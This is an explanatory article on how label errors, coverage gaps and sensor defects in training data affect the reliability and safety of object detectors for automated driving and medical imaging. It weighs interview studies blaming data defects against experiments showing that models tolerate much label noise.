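# How defects in training data affect the reliability and safety of perception models

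## Perception models, training data and what counts as a defect

A perception model is a program that takes in sensor data and reports which objects or conditions are present and, usually, where they are. An algorithm fits the model's rules to large numbers of examples, instead of engineers writing them by hand. Automated vehicles run such models on camera, radar and lidar (laser-ranging) data to find pedestrians, other vehicles and traffic signs, and in medicine they mark suspected lesions on X-ray and CT images. A common claim is that defects in the training data make these models unsafe. According to this claim, wrong or incomplete data cause a model to miss a real object, report one that is not there, or assign high confidence to a mistake, and someone gets hurt as a result. The claim involves several steps, and judging it requires some idea of how the models learn.

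Most of the evidence concerns object detectors, which are perception models that output boxes around objects, each with a class (such as "pedestrian" or "stop sign") and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

### Training a detector

Detectors learn from images in which an annotator has drawn a rectangle around each object and picked its class. Each rectangle and its class form an annotation, or label. During training, the network predicts boxes for an image, a formula called the loss function turns the disagreement between predictions and labels into a single number, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the network slightly to make that number smaller. This cycle repeats many times. No step checks whether the labels are correct, so if a label is wrong, the loss is smallest when the network reproduces the error.

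Most of any image carries no label, and how training treats those unlabelled areas affects the detector. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) described a detector that the survey *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still lists as a leading choice for driving and medical imaging. Its first stage covers the image with more than 20,000 reference boxes called anchors, nine at each of roughly 2,400 positions. A rule assigns target answers to anchors based on their overlap with labelled boxes, measured as intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. IoU ranges from 0 for separate boxes to 1 for identical ones. An anchor is a positive example if its IoU with a labelled box exceeds 0.7 or is the highest of any anchor for that box. It is a negative example, meaning background, if its IoU is below 0.3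 with every labelled box. The remaining anchors play no part in training.

In slightly simplified notation, the loss for an image is

L = (1/N) Σ C(pᵢ, yᵢ) + (λ/M) Σ yᵢ B(tᵢ, uᵢ)

where pᵢ is the predicted probability that anchor i contains an object and yᵢ is its target, 1 for a positive anchor and 0 for a negative one. C is the penalty for a wrong probability, and B is the penalty for the distance between the predicted box tᵢ and the labelled box uᵢ. N and M scale the two sums and λ balances them. Because yᵢ multiplies B, only positive anchors teach the network where to put a box.

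If nobody has labelled a pedestrian, the anchors directly over that person usually overlap no labelled box, so the rule sets yᵢ to 0, and the loss falls as the network lowers its probability of an object there. The missing annotation removes one example of a pedestrian from the training data and adds an example of "background" that looks exactly like a pedestrian.

Yang, Liang and Carin (2020) point out in *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem* that detectors are trained on the assumption, usually implicit, that a region without a box contains no object. A box that is present is very probably right, but the absence of a box is weak evidence that nothing is there. The standard loss treats both as equally reliable.

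The effect of a missing annotation depends on the detector's design. Faster R-CNN trains its first stage on only 256 sampled anchors per image, so the few that lie on an unlabelled person are rarely included. The second stage, however, classifies the regions that the first ranked as most object-like, and an unlabelled person is likely to be among them. *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* (2018) therefore attributes most of the damage to the second stage. One-stage detectors also treat unlabelled regions as background, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe in *Solving Missing-Annotation Object Detection with Background Recalibration Loss*.

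Detectors without anchors can also be penalised for detecting unlabelled objects. The detector in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) outputs a fixed number of predictions, many more than the number of objects in a typical image. During training, an algorithm pairs each labelled box with exactly one prediction, and every leftover prediction gets the target "no object". A prediction that lands on an unlabelled pedestrian will normally be a leftover. Because there are so many leftovers, their class penalty is given a tenth of the usual weight. This weakens the push towards "no object" but does not reverse it.

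### Scoring a detector

Engineers score a detector by running it on labelled images it did not train on and comparing its boxes with the labelled ones. Suppose a test image shows two pedestrians, and the near one has a labelled box 40 pixels wide and 100 tall. The detector outputs a box of the same size, 10 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 square pixels and together cover 5,000, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.6. The far pedestrian's labelled box is 20 by 50 pixels, and the detector's box cuts off the feet, leaving 20 by 40. These boxes share 800 square pixels and together cover 1,000, so the IoU is 0.8. The detector also outputs a third box, on a lamp post.

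Benchmarks commonly accept a prediction as correct if its class is right and its IoU exceeds 0.5. The pedestrian benchmark that TU Delft hosts, EuroCity Persons, also allows only one match per labelled person, so a second box on the same pedestrian counts as a false positive. Precision is the share of predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector found. Both change as one goes down the list from the most confident prediction to the least:

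| Confidence | Prediction | IoU | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | near pedestrian | 0.6 | correct | 1/1 | 1/2 |
| 0.7 | lamp post | 0 | false positive | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.4 | far pedestrian | 0.8 | correct | 2/3 | 2/2 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the precision-recall curve. Under the usual convention, precision here is 1 over the first half of the recall range and 2/3 over the second half, so AP = ½ × 1 + ½ × 2/3 ≈ 0.83. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over classes.

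The IoU threshold can change AP substantially. At 0.75, the box on the near pedestrian no longer counts, and AP drops to ½ × 1/3 ≈ 0.17, although the detector has not changed. *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms* explains that the main score for COCO, a large public dataset of everyday photographs, averages AP over thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The older PASCAL VOC benchmark uses only 0.50, so AP scores from different benchmarks are not comparable.

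Researchers who study pedestrian detection often prefer the miss rate, the share of real objects that the detector misses, which is 1 minus recall. The miss rate depends on the confidence cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.8, the detector above misses one of two pedestrians and raises no false alarms; with a cut-off of 0.3, it misses neither but raises one false alarm. Researchers therefore measure the miss rate at several levels of false positives per image and average the results. TU Delft takes the geometric mean over nine levels. The standard evaluation for the Caltech pedestrian dataset covers levels from one false positive per hundred images to one per image, according to *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016).

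None of these scores measures calibration, which is whether the confidence figures themselves are right. Halving all three figures in the example would leave AP at 0.83, because AP depends only on their order. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) defines calibration to mean that, of all the objects a model detects with confidence 0.8, about 80% should be correct detections. A vehicle that brakes only above a certain confidence depends on calibration.

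### Three kinds of data defect

A data defect is a property of a dataset that makes it misrepresent what the model must handle. The defect can be in the labels, the choice of scenes or the recordings.

Label defects are the most familiar. In *Evaluating the Effect of Common Annotation Faults on Object Detection Techniques*, Chan, Gujarati and colleagues found a COCO street scene in which a bus was labelled "truck" and a street light had a spurious "traffic light" box. To illustrate other defects, they added a box of the wrong size, a traffic light labelled "person" and a car with no box to the same scene. Medical images also have label defects, and labelling them correctly may require a radiologist or a biopsy. Yang and colleagues reproduce an image from the DeepLesion collection in which one lesion is labelled but two further nodules are not.

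Other label defects come from the labelling rules rather than from annotators' mistakes. In the interviews that Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) used to build a taxonomy of annotation errors in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, practitioners reported uncertainty over whether to label a pedestrian on a scooter. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for BSI, the British standards body, requires the box around a partly hidden traffic sign to enclose the whole sign. If half of a team follows that rule and the other half boxes only the visible part, the dataset is inconsistent even though each box is defensible. Burton makes the related point that the requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road" is not usable until someone has defined what counts as a pedestrian, at what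 distance and behind how much obstruction. Until then, it is unclear whether leaving a half-hidden child unlabelled is an error.

Coverage defects are gaps in a dataset, and they can exist even when every label is right. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of electric scooters, which many detection datasets predate. A detector trained on such data would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. The paper also mentions wheelchair users, who appear in street data but far less often than people on foot. Hawkins gives the example of a system for British roads trained on German images, which contain some signs that Britain does not use and too little heavy rain. His remedy is to delete the irrelevant signs and add synthetic rain. A gap is a defect only if it affects the operational design domain, which is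 the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is meant to work. For example, a lack of snow images is a defect for a car driven in Norway but not for one used only in Singapore.

Sensor defects are in the recordings themselves. Vehicles combine camera and lidar data, which must be aligned in time and position. If the lidar clock runs a tenth of a second behind the camera, a car crossing at 50 km/h appears about 1.4 metres away from its own image, so a box drawn accurately in one sensor's data will be in the wrong place in the other's. Poor calibration, here meaning incorrect values for where each sensor points, also misaligns stationary objects. A change of camera between training and use is a gap in coverage rather than a sensor defect, because each recording may be sound and yet unlike what the deployed model receives.

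### Random and systematic errors, training and test data

An error rate alone gives little information about a dataset. Suppose the training images contain 10,000 pedestrians, 500 of them at night. If one team of annotators overlooks 5% of the pedestrians at random, about 475 of those at night are still labelled. A second team, working on dim screens, overlooks every pedestrian at night and none by day. It also misses 5%, but its dataset has no labelled pedestrians at night and treats all 500 as background. The first team's errors are random, meaning unrelated to the content of the scene, while the second team's are systematic, meaning they recur for particular objects or conditions.

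Random errors do not always cancel out, though. Boxes that lie too far left as often as too far right have no average direction. Missing annotations all push towards "background", however evenly they fall across the scenes. (Vehicle safety standards use the same words in another sense, where, as Burton explains, "random" describes hardware faults and "systematic" describes errors in a system, its hardware or its software.)

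A defect in training data can change the model. Abrecht and colleagues note that a defect in test data changes only the model's score, which may go up or down. In the earlier image with two pedestrians, if the annotator had overlooked the far one, the detector's first prediction would find every labelled pedestrian, and AP would rise from 0.83 to 1. If instead both pedestrians were labelled but the "lamp post" was really a third person whom the annotator had missed, all three predictions would be right and the true AP would be 1, but the measured AP would still be 0.83.

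Annotation errors are hard to detect when they occur in both the training and test data. For example, if annotators skip pedestrians at night in both sets, the test does not penalize a detector that has learned to ignore them. Hawkins wants people outside the development team to create the final verification data, which helps only if they do not make the same errors.

### From a defect to an injury

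A defect in a dataset is several steps away from an injury. With the night-time pedestrians as the example, the claimed chain has four links:

1. From defect to learned function: after training on images in which pedestrians at night have no boxes, the detector gives low confidence to people in the dark.
2. From learned function to perception error: on a particular night someone crosses the road, and the detector reports nothing.
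3. From perception error to hazardous behaviour: the car does not brake.
4. From hazardous behaviour to harm: the car hits the person.

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, deals with hazards that arise even though no component has broken. Abrecht and colleagues use its terms to describe how a model can have a "functional insufficiency" that has no effect until a "triggering condition", such as an unfamiliar road sign, leads to a wrong output, which may then cause hazardous behaviour. In Burton's causal model, insufficiencies come from limitations in the training data or the architecture, and a wrong output becomes dangerous only if later processing fails to compensate for it. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) also proposes a causal model for the insufficiencies of AI components in vehicles.

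A defect in training data may not lead to an accident, because any step between the two can fail to occur. Chan and colleagues pair every kind of annotation fault with a possible accident, but they also observe that detectors learn from thousands of images, so an occasional fault may not affect overall accuracy. A weakness in the trained model has no effect until the vehicle meets a situation that triggers it. Even then, the wrong output may be harmless. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a model that mistakes an unfamiliar sign meaning "stop" for another sign that also means "stop". Hawkins requires correct detection of a stop sign in 95% of the video frames within 80 metres, which allows some misses because the vehicle has many frames in which to find the sign. False detections are also dangerous, since a car that brakes for a nonexistent sign risks a collision from behind. Even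 when an error does create a hazard, a driver may intervene or a pedestrian may step back.

People disagree about how much data defects contribute to perception failures. Some see defects as a root cause and think they lead to failures often enough that better data is the main remedy. Others accept that datasets are full of errors but doubt that these errors greatly affect what a model learns, arguing that training on enough examples makes up for most of them, especially random ones. A third group emphasizes factors outside the dataset. They argue that nobody can say what a correct label is without a specification of what the model must detect, and that whether a missed pedestrian becomes an emergency depends on the other sensors, the decision software and the conditions in which the vehicle may drive. Experiments and accident records can settle part of this dispute. The rest is about which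 cause to call the "root" when several things had to go wrong together.

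## The case that data defects are a root cause of perception failure

Many people who build or check perception systems think that failures start in the data. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) lists "every annotation error ripples downstream" among the lessons from its interviews. (RE stands for requirements engineering, the work of settling what a system must do.) Saeeda and colleagues used the same interviews to build the taxonomy of annotation errors mentioned earlier, and one expert who reviewed it explained, "Systematic errors lead to ML models learning incorrect patterns."

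These statements rest on the same argument. A model has no source of truth except its data, so it learns recurring errors as if they were rules. If the test data contain the same errors, the scores do not reveal the damage, and the defect becomes apparent only when the system is in use.

### The four steps in detail

Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people from five companies in the Swedish car industry for *Automotive Perception Software Development*. They point out that a model that learns its rules from data will also learn any bias in the data. Engineers still choose the architecture and the loss function, but if a person in the training data is unlabelled, neither supplies the missing label.

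A model can learn a recurring labelling error as a rule when the error correlates with something visible in the image. An expert in the taxonomy study gave the example of red cars that annotators systematically mislabel. A detector can distinguish red from other colours, so it can fit the error exactly. It would not have this cue if annotators had mislabelled the same number of cars across all colours. Errors can also recur for reasons that aren't visible in the image, such as an annotator being tired at the end of a shift, and these affect the model much as random errors do.

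Safety engineers make the same point more cautiously. Abrecht and colleagues, who work at Bosch, list insufficient labelling quality among fourteen "safety concerns", their name for the sources of weakness in a neural network. They write that poor or wrong labels may introduce systematic errors into the model, whether the labels come from people, sensors or other algorithms. Poor test labels may also lead a team to pick a model that performs unexpectedly badly in the field. But they do not rank labelling above the other thirteen concerns, and they add in a footnote that a little label noise in training may even help a model generalise.

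Automated checks can miss an error that training and test data share. Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, interviewed 16 practitioners, nine of them in automotive and safety-critical AI. One engineer's team has too much lidar data to inspect by hand, so it trains a first model, runs it over all the data and treats an unusually high loss as a sign that the annotation is wrong. This method finds labels that depart from the usual pattern. If the labels consistently repeat the same error, however, the model learns it, the loss is low and the check misses the error.

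According to Gopinath and colleagues, each team tends to own one data source, one model or one check, and a defect can pass through several stages that all look correct. Teams may then see the defect only in the behaviour of the finished system. In one of their examples, a product owner who analyses crash data explained that the most severe crashes destroy the vehicle's recording hardware. A team can study 10,000 crashes and still lack the worst 10%, which by this person's estimate account for 95% of fatal accidents. Inspecting the recorded crashes would not reveal that the others are missing.

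The reasoning holds for errors that are systematic, visible to the model and present in both the training and test data. It does not establish how many real errors meet these conditions, or how often they matter on the road. Proponents rely mainly on practitioners' reports for evidence on both.

### Data cascades

The best-known study of this kind is *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021). The researchers, all at Google, interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa between May and July 2020. The interviewees worked on applications where mistakes can hurt people, such as cancer diagnosis, landslide detection and loan decisions. The title is a remark by an interviewee who works in healthcare in India.

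Sambasivan and colleagues coined the term "data cascade" for "compounding events causing negative, downstream effects from data issues", which leave a project with problems that someone must fix later. They read each transcript for triggers, impacts and signals of data trouble in the speaker's own experience. By this count, 92% of the practitioners had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a given project. The researchers sorted the cascades into four types, and one person could report several:

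| Type of cascade | Share of practitioners | Typical trigger | Typical effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with a messy physical world | 54.7% | Clean training data, messy live data | Complete model failure, abandoned projects, harm to the people served |
| Too little expertise in the application | 43.4% | Engineers deciding without specialists what the data mean | Costly rework, harm to the people served |
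| Conflicting rewards | 32.1% | Data collectors with little to gain from careful work | Costly rework, a change of data source, abandoned projects |
| Poor documentation across organisations | 20.8% | Missing records of how and when someone collected the data | Discarded datasets, wasted effort |

Cascades of the first type took the longest to appear, sometimes two to three years, and almost always appeared after deployment. In one case, developers used noise-free images to train a model for detecting eye disease because such images give high scores. In production, small specks of dust on the images were enough to make the model fail. In another project, on road safety in India, even a slight camera movement in bad weather could stop the system from detecting traffic violations. Both systems worked at launch and failed only when dust or wind affected the images, long after the decision to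 collect only clean ones.

Sambasivan and colleagues distinguish "goodness-of-fit", how well a model matches its data, from "goodness-of-data", how well the data match the world. Practitioners had no standard measure of goodness-of-data, and the goodness-of-fit scores they relied on did not reveal defects in the data. One team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike, and wildlife patrollers disputed its predictions. After working through the problem with the patrollers, the team learned that most poaching attacks were missing from the data. Even if a model fit such a dataset perfectly, patrols that followed its predictions could still go to the wrong places.

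The 92% figure means that about 49 of 53 people, in interviews about data quality, reported data trouble. It does not mean that 92% of projects failed, or that data caused 92% of failures, because the study did not count failures with other causes. The definition of a cascade is also broad enough to include both a robotics team that lost four months of recordings through poor documentation and a team whose model could leave a patient to go blind. Only 21 of the 53 people worked mainly on computer vision, and the category that includes self-driving cars had four people.

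Many of the cascades also don't involve what people usually mean by bad data. The eye-disease images were excellent, but their coverage was inadequate. Some teams fixed such problems by deliberately adding noisy images. One practitioner said that this often lowers the quality of the dataset while improving the model.

### Eighteen types of annotation error

The taxonomy by Saeeda and colleagues is narrower and closer to driving. It rests on 19 interviews with 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes, among them a carmaker, its suppliers and an annotation firm. The interviews came to more than 50 hours. Two researchers coded about 1,050 passages, and the team arrived at 64 candidate codes. It then dropped every code that came up three times or fewer and ended with 18 types of error:

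| Dimension | Error types |
|---|---|
| Completeness: is everything there? | Missing attributes, no feedback loop, privacy and compliance omissions, missing edge cases, selection bias, poor sensor synchronisation or calibration |
| Accuracy: is the label right? | Wrong class, faulty bounding box, wrong level of detail, insufficient guidance, bias-driven errors |
| Consistency: would others label it the same way? | Disagreement between annotators, ambiguous instructions, ignorance of the data's purpose, misaligned hand-offs, limited review and logging, lack of standards, misalignment between sensors |

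At least seven of the 18 are not errors in a label. Insufficient guidance, limited review and the lack of a feedback loop are ways in which an organisation lets errors through. The researchers acknowledge this and include them to cover the whole process. The list is sensible as a checklist, and the carmaker's safety expert compared it to the catalogues of failure modes that engineers use for mechanical parts. However, it mixes defects with the conditions that produced them, which is a problem for establishing cause.

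Four experts then reviewed the taxonomy. One worked for the carmaker, one for a first-tier supplier and two for second-tier suppliers. They considered the most damaging errors to be systematic mislabelling, vague instructions and missing edge cases, which are rare or ambiguous situations such as a pedestrian half hidden at night. Their ranking agrees with the four-step argument, in which the dangerous errors are the ones that recur, but it is the judgement of four people. One reviewer from a second-tier supplier asked for a matrix of severity and probability, which the taxonomy did not yet have. The researchers also call for studies that relate each error type to measured model performance.

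How often a problem is mentioned is a poor substitute for such measurements. The most common complaints were ambiguous instructions, insufficient guidance, selection bias and the missing feedback loop, perhaps because everyone in a supply chain encounters them every week. A rare error with serious consequences could fall below the threshold of four mentions. The reviewers still considered some rarely mentioned problems significant, including human fatigue and poor automatic pre-labels.

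### One error on its way from the client to the model

None of the published accounts traces a single error from a contract to a collision, but together they cover much of that sequence of events. *RE for AI in Practice* mentions uncertainty over whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. A carmaker could order labels for "pedestrians" without specifying whether to include construction workers.

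The order goes to a supplier, which may pass it to an annotation company. One researcher told Saeeda and colleagues that carmakers may not share their requirements with suppliers directly, and that "by the time they reach annotators, the instructions are incomplete or altered." Another expert complained of guidelines 140 pages long. Annotators often do not know what the labels are for, so they cannot work out for themselves that an emergency braking system must detect a man with a shovel. In this example, they decide that he is not a pedestrian and do not draw a box around him.

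A reviewer may not catch the omission. Saeeda and colleagues report that tight deadlines led one team to cut manual checks from 10% to 5%. And a reviewer who interprets "pedestrian" the same way as the annotator will see nothing to correct. The dataset then goes back up the supply chain with a quality report that shows no problem.

The next steps in this account are inference. Helmets and bright vests are easy to see, so a detector could learn to treat people who wear them as background. If the same annotators labelled the test images under the same guidelines, the test score does not drop. The team may first notice the problem on a test drive past roadworks, and may then struggle to find its source. One interviewee could not tell which version of the annotations had caused which problem. Another said that saving days on annotation had led to months of debugging, and a third said that rework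 took three times the original effort.

Serious omissions occur in real datasets labelled by professionals. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) examined driving data labelled by leading vendors and found errors in 32 of 46 scenes from a public Lyft dataset. In one 15-second scene from an internal dataset, annotators had missed 24 objects. Both the vendor and a first internal audit had overlooked a motorcycle that was close to the vehicle but visible for less than a second.

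Kang and colleagues warn that such errors can make trained models unsafe, but they did not isolate that effect. They observe that a model trained on their own audited data outperformed one trained on the Lyft data, which they attribute mainly to label noise. The two datasets also differ in their classes, sampling rate and sensor layout, any of which could contribute to the gap.

The example also raises the question of what causes the defects, and two accounts place the root cause before the dataset. Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025), in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, trace the defects to the client's instructions. They propose a form on which client and annotators agree on the purpose and the classes before work begins, and a template for rules about difficult cases, such as the reflection of a pedestrian. They matched their proposal to the 18 error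 types and concluded that it addresses root causes behind them, though they describe the evaluation as preliminary. Sambasivan and colleagues trace the defects further back, to an industry that rewards people for new models and not for careful data work.

### What interviews can and cannot establish

The main objection to these interview studies is that they record what practitioners believe without measuring the effect of data defects. If an engineer blames vague annotation instructions for a missed pedestrian, testing that explanation would require correcting the labels, retraining the same model and checking whether it now detects the pedestrian. The studies did not do this. *RE for AI in Practice* nevertheless states that its experts' remarks "establish a causal link" between annotation requirements, data quality and system performance, citing three interviewees. Gopinath and colleagues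 are more careful and note that the arrows in their diagram are "not causal claims".

Experienced engineers can be wrong about causes in their own projects. *Belief & Evidence in Empirical Software Engineering* (Devanbu, Zimmermann and Bird, 2016) compared the beliefs of developers at Microsoft with data from their projects. According to the summary in *Views on Quality Requirements in Academia and Practice* (2020), the developers held strong beliefs that came mainly from personal experience and did not necessarily match the evidence from their projects. The Microsoft study concerned ordinary software. Causes are probably harder to see in a neural network, where one practitioner in the 2026 study could find "just a bunch of tensors" (arrays of numbers) to inspect.

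Saeeda and colleagues also recruited people with experience of annotation or of developing AI models for driving, and asked them about annotation. Someone who checks labels all day will know of many failures that seem to begin with labels, and will hear less about failures that begin in the braking software. Some interviewees also have a commercial interest, since they work for companies that sell annotation. One of the taxonomy's authors works for such a company, Kognic. None of this makes the testimony false, but it would probably push the answers towards blaming annotation.

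The automotive papers are not independent confirmations. The taxonomy and *RE for AI in Practice* come from the same 19 interviews, and Peng and colleagues build on both. Heyn and colleagues held separate interviews, but two of their co-authors also worked on the later studies. Saeeda and colleagues report high agreement between coders (a Cohen's kappa of 0.8, where 1 is perfect), which means that two researchers read the transcripts similarly but is not evidence that the interviewees were right.

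Interviews are much better evidence of what the interviewees saw themselves. A quality manager knows whether the company halved its manual checks, and an annotator knows whether the guidelines covered construction workers. One reliable witness is enough to show that a kind of defect exists. The studies are therefore strong evidence that systematic errors arise in ordinary commercial work and survive review, partly because of budgets and hand-offs. An experiment on a public dataset could not have shown how these errors arise and persist in commercial work.

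Accounts of a particular failure also deserve more weight than general opinions. For example, the training data lacked most poaching attacks, which others could check without any theory of how the model works. A team that adds noisy images and finds that its model now handles them has run a small experiment, even if it published no numbers.

Interviews cannot show how many more pedestrians a detector misses because of a given defect, or whether a better architecture or a second sensor would have helped more. But they can help researchers decide what to measure. If the four reviewers are right about systematic mislabelling, removing the boxes of every construction worker from a training set should make a detector miss far more construction workers than removing the same number of boxes from randomly chosen pedestrians. Researchers can test this prediction by fault injection, which means adding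 known errors to the training data and measuring the result.

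## The case that models tolerate most data defects

People who doubt that label errors do much harm can accept nearly everything in the interviews, including that annotators misread vague guidelines and reviewers let the resulting errors through. They argue that a mistake that occurs once has very little influence, because a large training set holds more than a million labelled objects and each update to the network averages over many of them. On this view, a team with a fixed budget should usually spend it on more scenes, and more varied ones, before spending anything on cleaner labels.

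### A hundred random labels for every clean one

The classic statement of this view is *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017). The experiments used image classification, in which a model assigns one class to a whole image and draws no boxes around objects. Rolnick and colleagues kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added a number of randomly labelled images for each one. They trained networks on this mixture and tested them on clean data.

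| Dataset | Random labels per clean label | Accuracy of the best network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | 10 | 85% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 5 | 70% (right class among the top five guesses) |

The MNIST result is possible because the correct label is still the most common one for each digit. A random label is right one time in ten. Among 101 labels for images of a seven, one correct and 100 random, about 11 are "7", and each of the other nine digits appears about 10 times. A network that averages over enough images can detect this difference of about one label in a hundred.

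The averaging happens within each batch, the group of images used for a single update. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the random labels in a batch push the network in directions that roughly cancel, while the correct ones add up. Their networks did tolerate more noise when trained with larger batches. When the researchers replaced the random labels with their exact average effect, which simulates an infinitely large batch, accuracy did not fall as the noise rose. This agrees with a mathematical proof that errors spread evenly over the classes leave the best decision unchanged.

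Networks need more data to tolerate noisier labels, though. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 clean labels when each came with 10 random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. The full training sets then held 22,000 and 510,000 images. The number of clean labels needed grew slightly faster than the ratio of random to clean labels, and extra data beyond that number hardly helped.

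Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct examples does more damage than gaining incorrect ones, so adding wrong labels to a sufficient supply of right ones does less harm than replacing right labels with wrong ones. They add that clean labels are always better than the same number of noisy ones, and that experts still need to check the test set.

The experiments also included non-uniform errors. With 20 noisy labels per clean one, accuracy held up as one wrong class became more common, until that class was almost as frequent as the right one. In all of these tests, the wrong label could depend on the true class but not on the image. The tests did not include labelling every crossed seven as "1", for example, which would be the equivalent of the mislabelled red cars in the taxonomy interviews.

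### Common patterns first, exceptions later

Averaging is only part of the explanation, because a large network can eventually memorise any set of labels, even random ones. The order in which it learns protects it. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, compared small networks trained on real images with networks trained on noise. They trained a network for a single pass through the data, repeated this from 100 random starting points and recorded which of 1,000 images it got wrong. The network got some real images right almost every time and others wrong almost every time, while the results differed much less between noise images. They interpret this to mean that real images share simple patterns, which the network learns in the first pass, and that it memorises the exceptions afterwards.

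A small calculation shows why. Suppose a training set has 1,000 pedestrians, and annotators have marked 50 of them, at random, as background. Under the usual classification loss, each example pushes the network's score with a strength of p − y, where p is the predicted probability of a pedestrian and y is the label, 1 or 0. As long as the network relies on what all pedestrians have in common, it gives them all the same p, and the total push is

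950(p − 1) + 50p = 1000p − 950

which is zero at p = 0.95. The network therefore settles on "pedestrian" with high confidence, for the mislabelled people too. To reduce the loss further, it has to find something that singles out the 50. Because the errors were random, only accidental details will do, such as the shop window behind one particular person. Each detail helps with a single image, so the network learns it slowly and late.

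Engineers take advantage of this delay through early stopping. They regularly score the network on a validation set, labelled data held back from training, and stop training when the score no longer improves. Saif, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors*, stop after five checks without improvement. They use validation labels with the same kinds of error as the training labels, because a project with noisy training labels rarely has clean ones to check against. If those errors are random, they should lower the score by a similar amount at every check and leave the best stopping point roughly unchanged. Arpit and colleagues found that other restraints on training also help. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, made it harder for the network to memorise noise and didn't hurt performance on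 real data.

There is some evidence that object detectors behave the same way. In *AutoVDC*, a Mercedes-Benz study, Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues (2025) corrupted about 15% of the annotations in a large set of driving images and trained a detector on that set. They then ran it on separate images with the same kinds of injected error. Its predictions disagreed with 86% of the wrong annotations, so it had mostly not learned to reproduce such errors. However, it was not a very good detector, since only 19% of its disagreements pointed to an injected error.

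The protection depends on the errors having nothing in common. If the 50 mislabelled pedestrians all crossed at night, the network can learn the error as early as any other simple pattern. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, call such cases "easy-but-noisy" and warn that methods which correct labels using a network's early predictions can amplify the error with each round.

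### Detectors trained on machine-made labels

The argument has mattered more in practice since 2025, because foundation models (large models trained on very broad data) can now label a dataset at almost no cost. Their labels contain many errors, so training a detector on those labels directly tests how well it tolerates errors.

Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues ran the most extensive comparison in *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025). They used three foundation models, which accept class names as text, to label the training images of four public datasets. They then trained small detectors from scratch on either these labels or the original human ones, and scored both on the same human-labelled validation images. The scores below are mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

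| Dataset | Trained on human labels | Trained on machine labels | Share of the score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC (web images, 20 classes) | 0.817 | 0.768 | 94% |
| COCO (everyday photographs, 80 classes) | 0.588 | 0.538 | 91% |
| BDD (driving scenes, 10 classes) | 0.434 | 0.298 (best result) | 69% |

Griffin and colleagues estimate that an annotation service would charge about $124,000 for the boxes in all four training sets. The machine labels cost $1.18. A team could spend the savings on a larger detector, and on COCO the larger of two detectors scored higher with machine labels (0.538) than the smaller one did with human labels (0.496). Results were much worse on the driving images. Griffin and colleagues attribute this to the labels rather than to the difficulty of the scenes, since the foundation models had been trained on few pictures taken from a car.

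The comparison also shows which errors a detector tolerates. A foundation model gives each box a confidence score, and a team must choose the minimum score for keeping a box as a label. On PASCAL VOC, only about 60% of the labels kept at a low threshold matched a human box, but they covered 89% of the objects. At a high threshold, 94% of the labels matched, but they covered 56% of the objects. Some of the unmatched boxes were real objects that people had missed. A small detector scored 0.715 when trained on the low-threshold labels and 0.612 when trained on the high-threshold ones. Spurious boxes evidently do less harm than missing ones, which is consistent with fault-injection results showing that extra boxes at random positions have little effect.

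Companies that develop automated vehicles already rely on machine labels. *Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2026) classifies the early public benchmarks, such as KITTI and nuScenes, as human-labelled, and the large planning datasets that followed from 2024, such as nuPlan, as machine-labelled. Newer datasets for testing rare situations are human-labelled again.

The largest published case comes from Waymo. In *STELLAR*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 50 million driving examples from a collection with 431 billion boxes. People had annotated only a small part of the collection, and a labelling model trained on that part produced the remaining labels. Unlike a model in a moving car, the labelling model could use future frames. For instance, it can locate a cyclist hidden behind a van by using frames recorded after the cyclist reappears.

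Li and colleagues measured what each source of labels contributed. A mid-sized model trained only on the 798 recordings in the public Waymo Open Dataset scored 66.8 out of 100 on a version of average precision that also rewards the correct heading. Training the model first on the machine-labelled examples raised the score to 71.5, and adding a stage with 600,000 human-annotated segments, just over 1% of the number of machine-labelled ones, raised it to 75.7. The comparison is rough because each stage also added training time, but it supports both sides of the argument, since machine labels helped a great deal and a far smaller number of human labels then helped almost as much.

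Another of their experiments is stronger evidence that models tolerate most data defects, because it held training time constant. A small model trained for 160,000 steps to imitate the largest model's outputs and for 40,000 steps on human labels. It scored 4.7% higher than the same model trained on human labels for all 200,000 steps.

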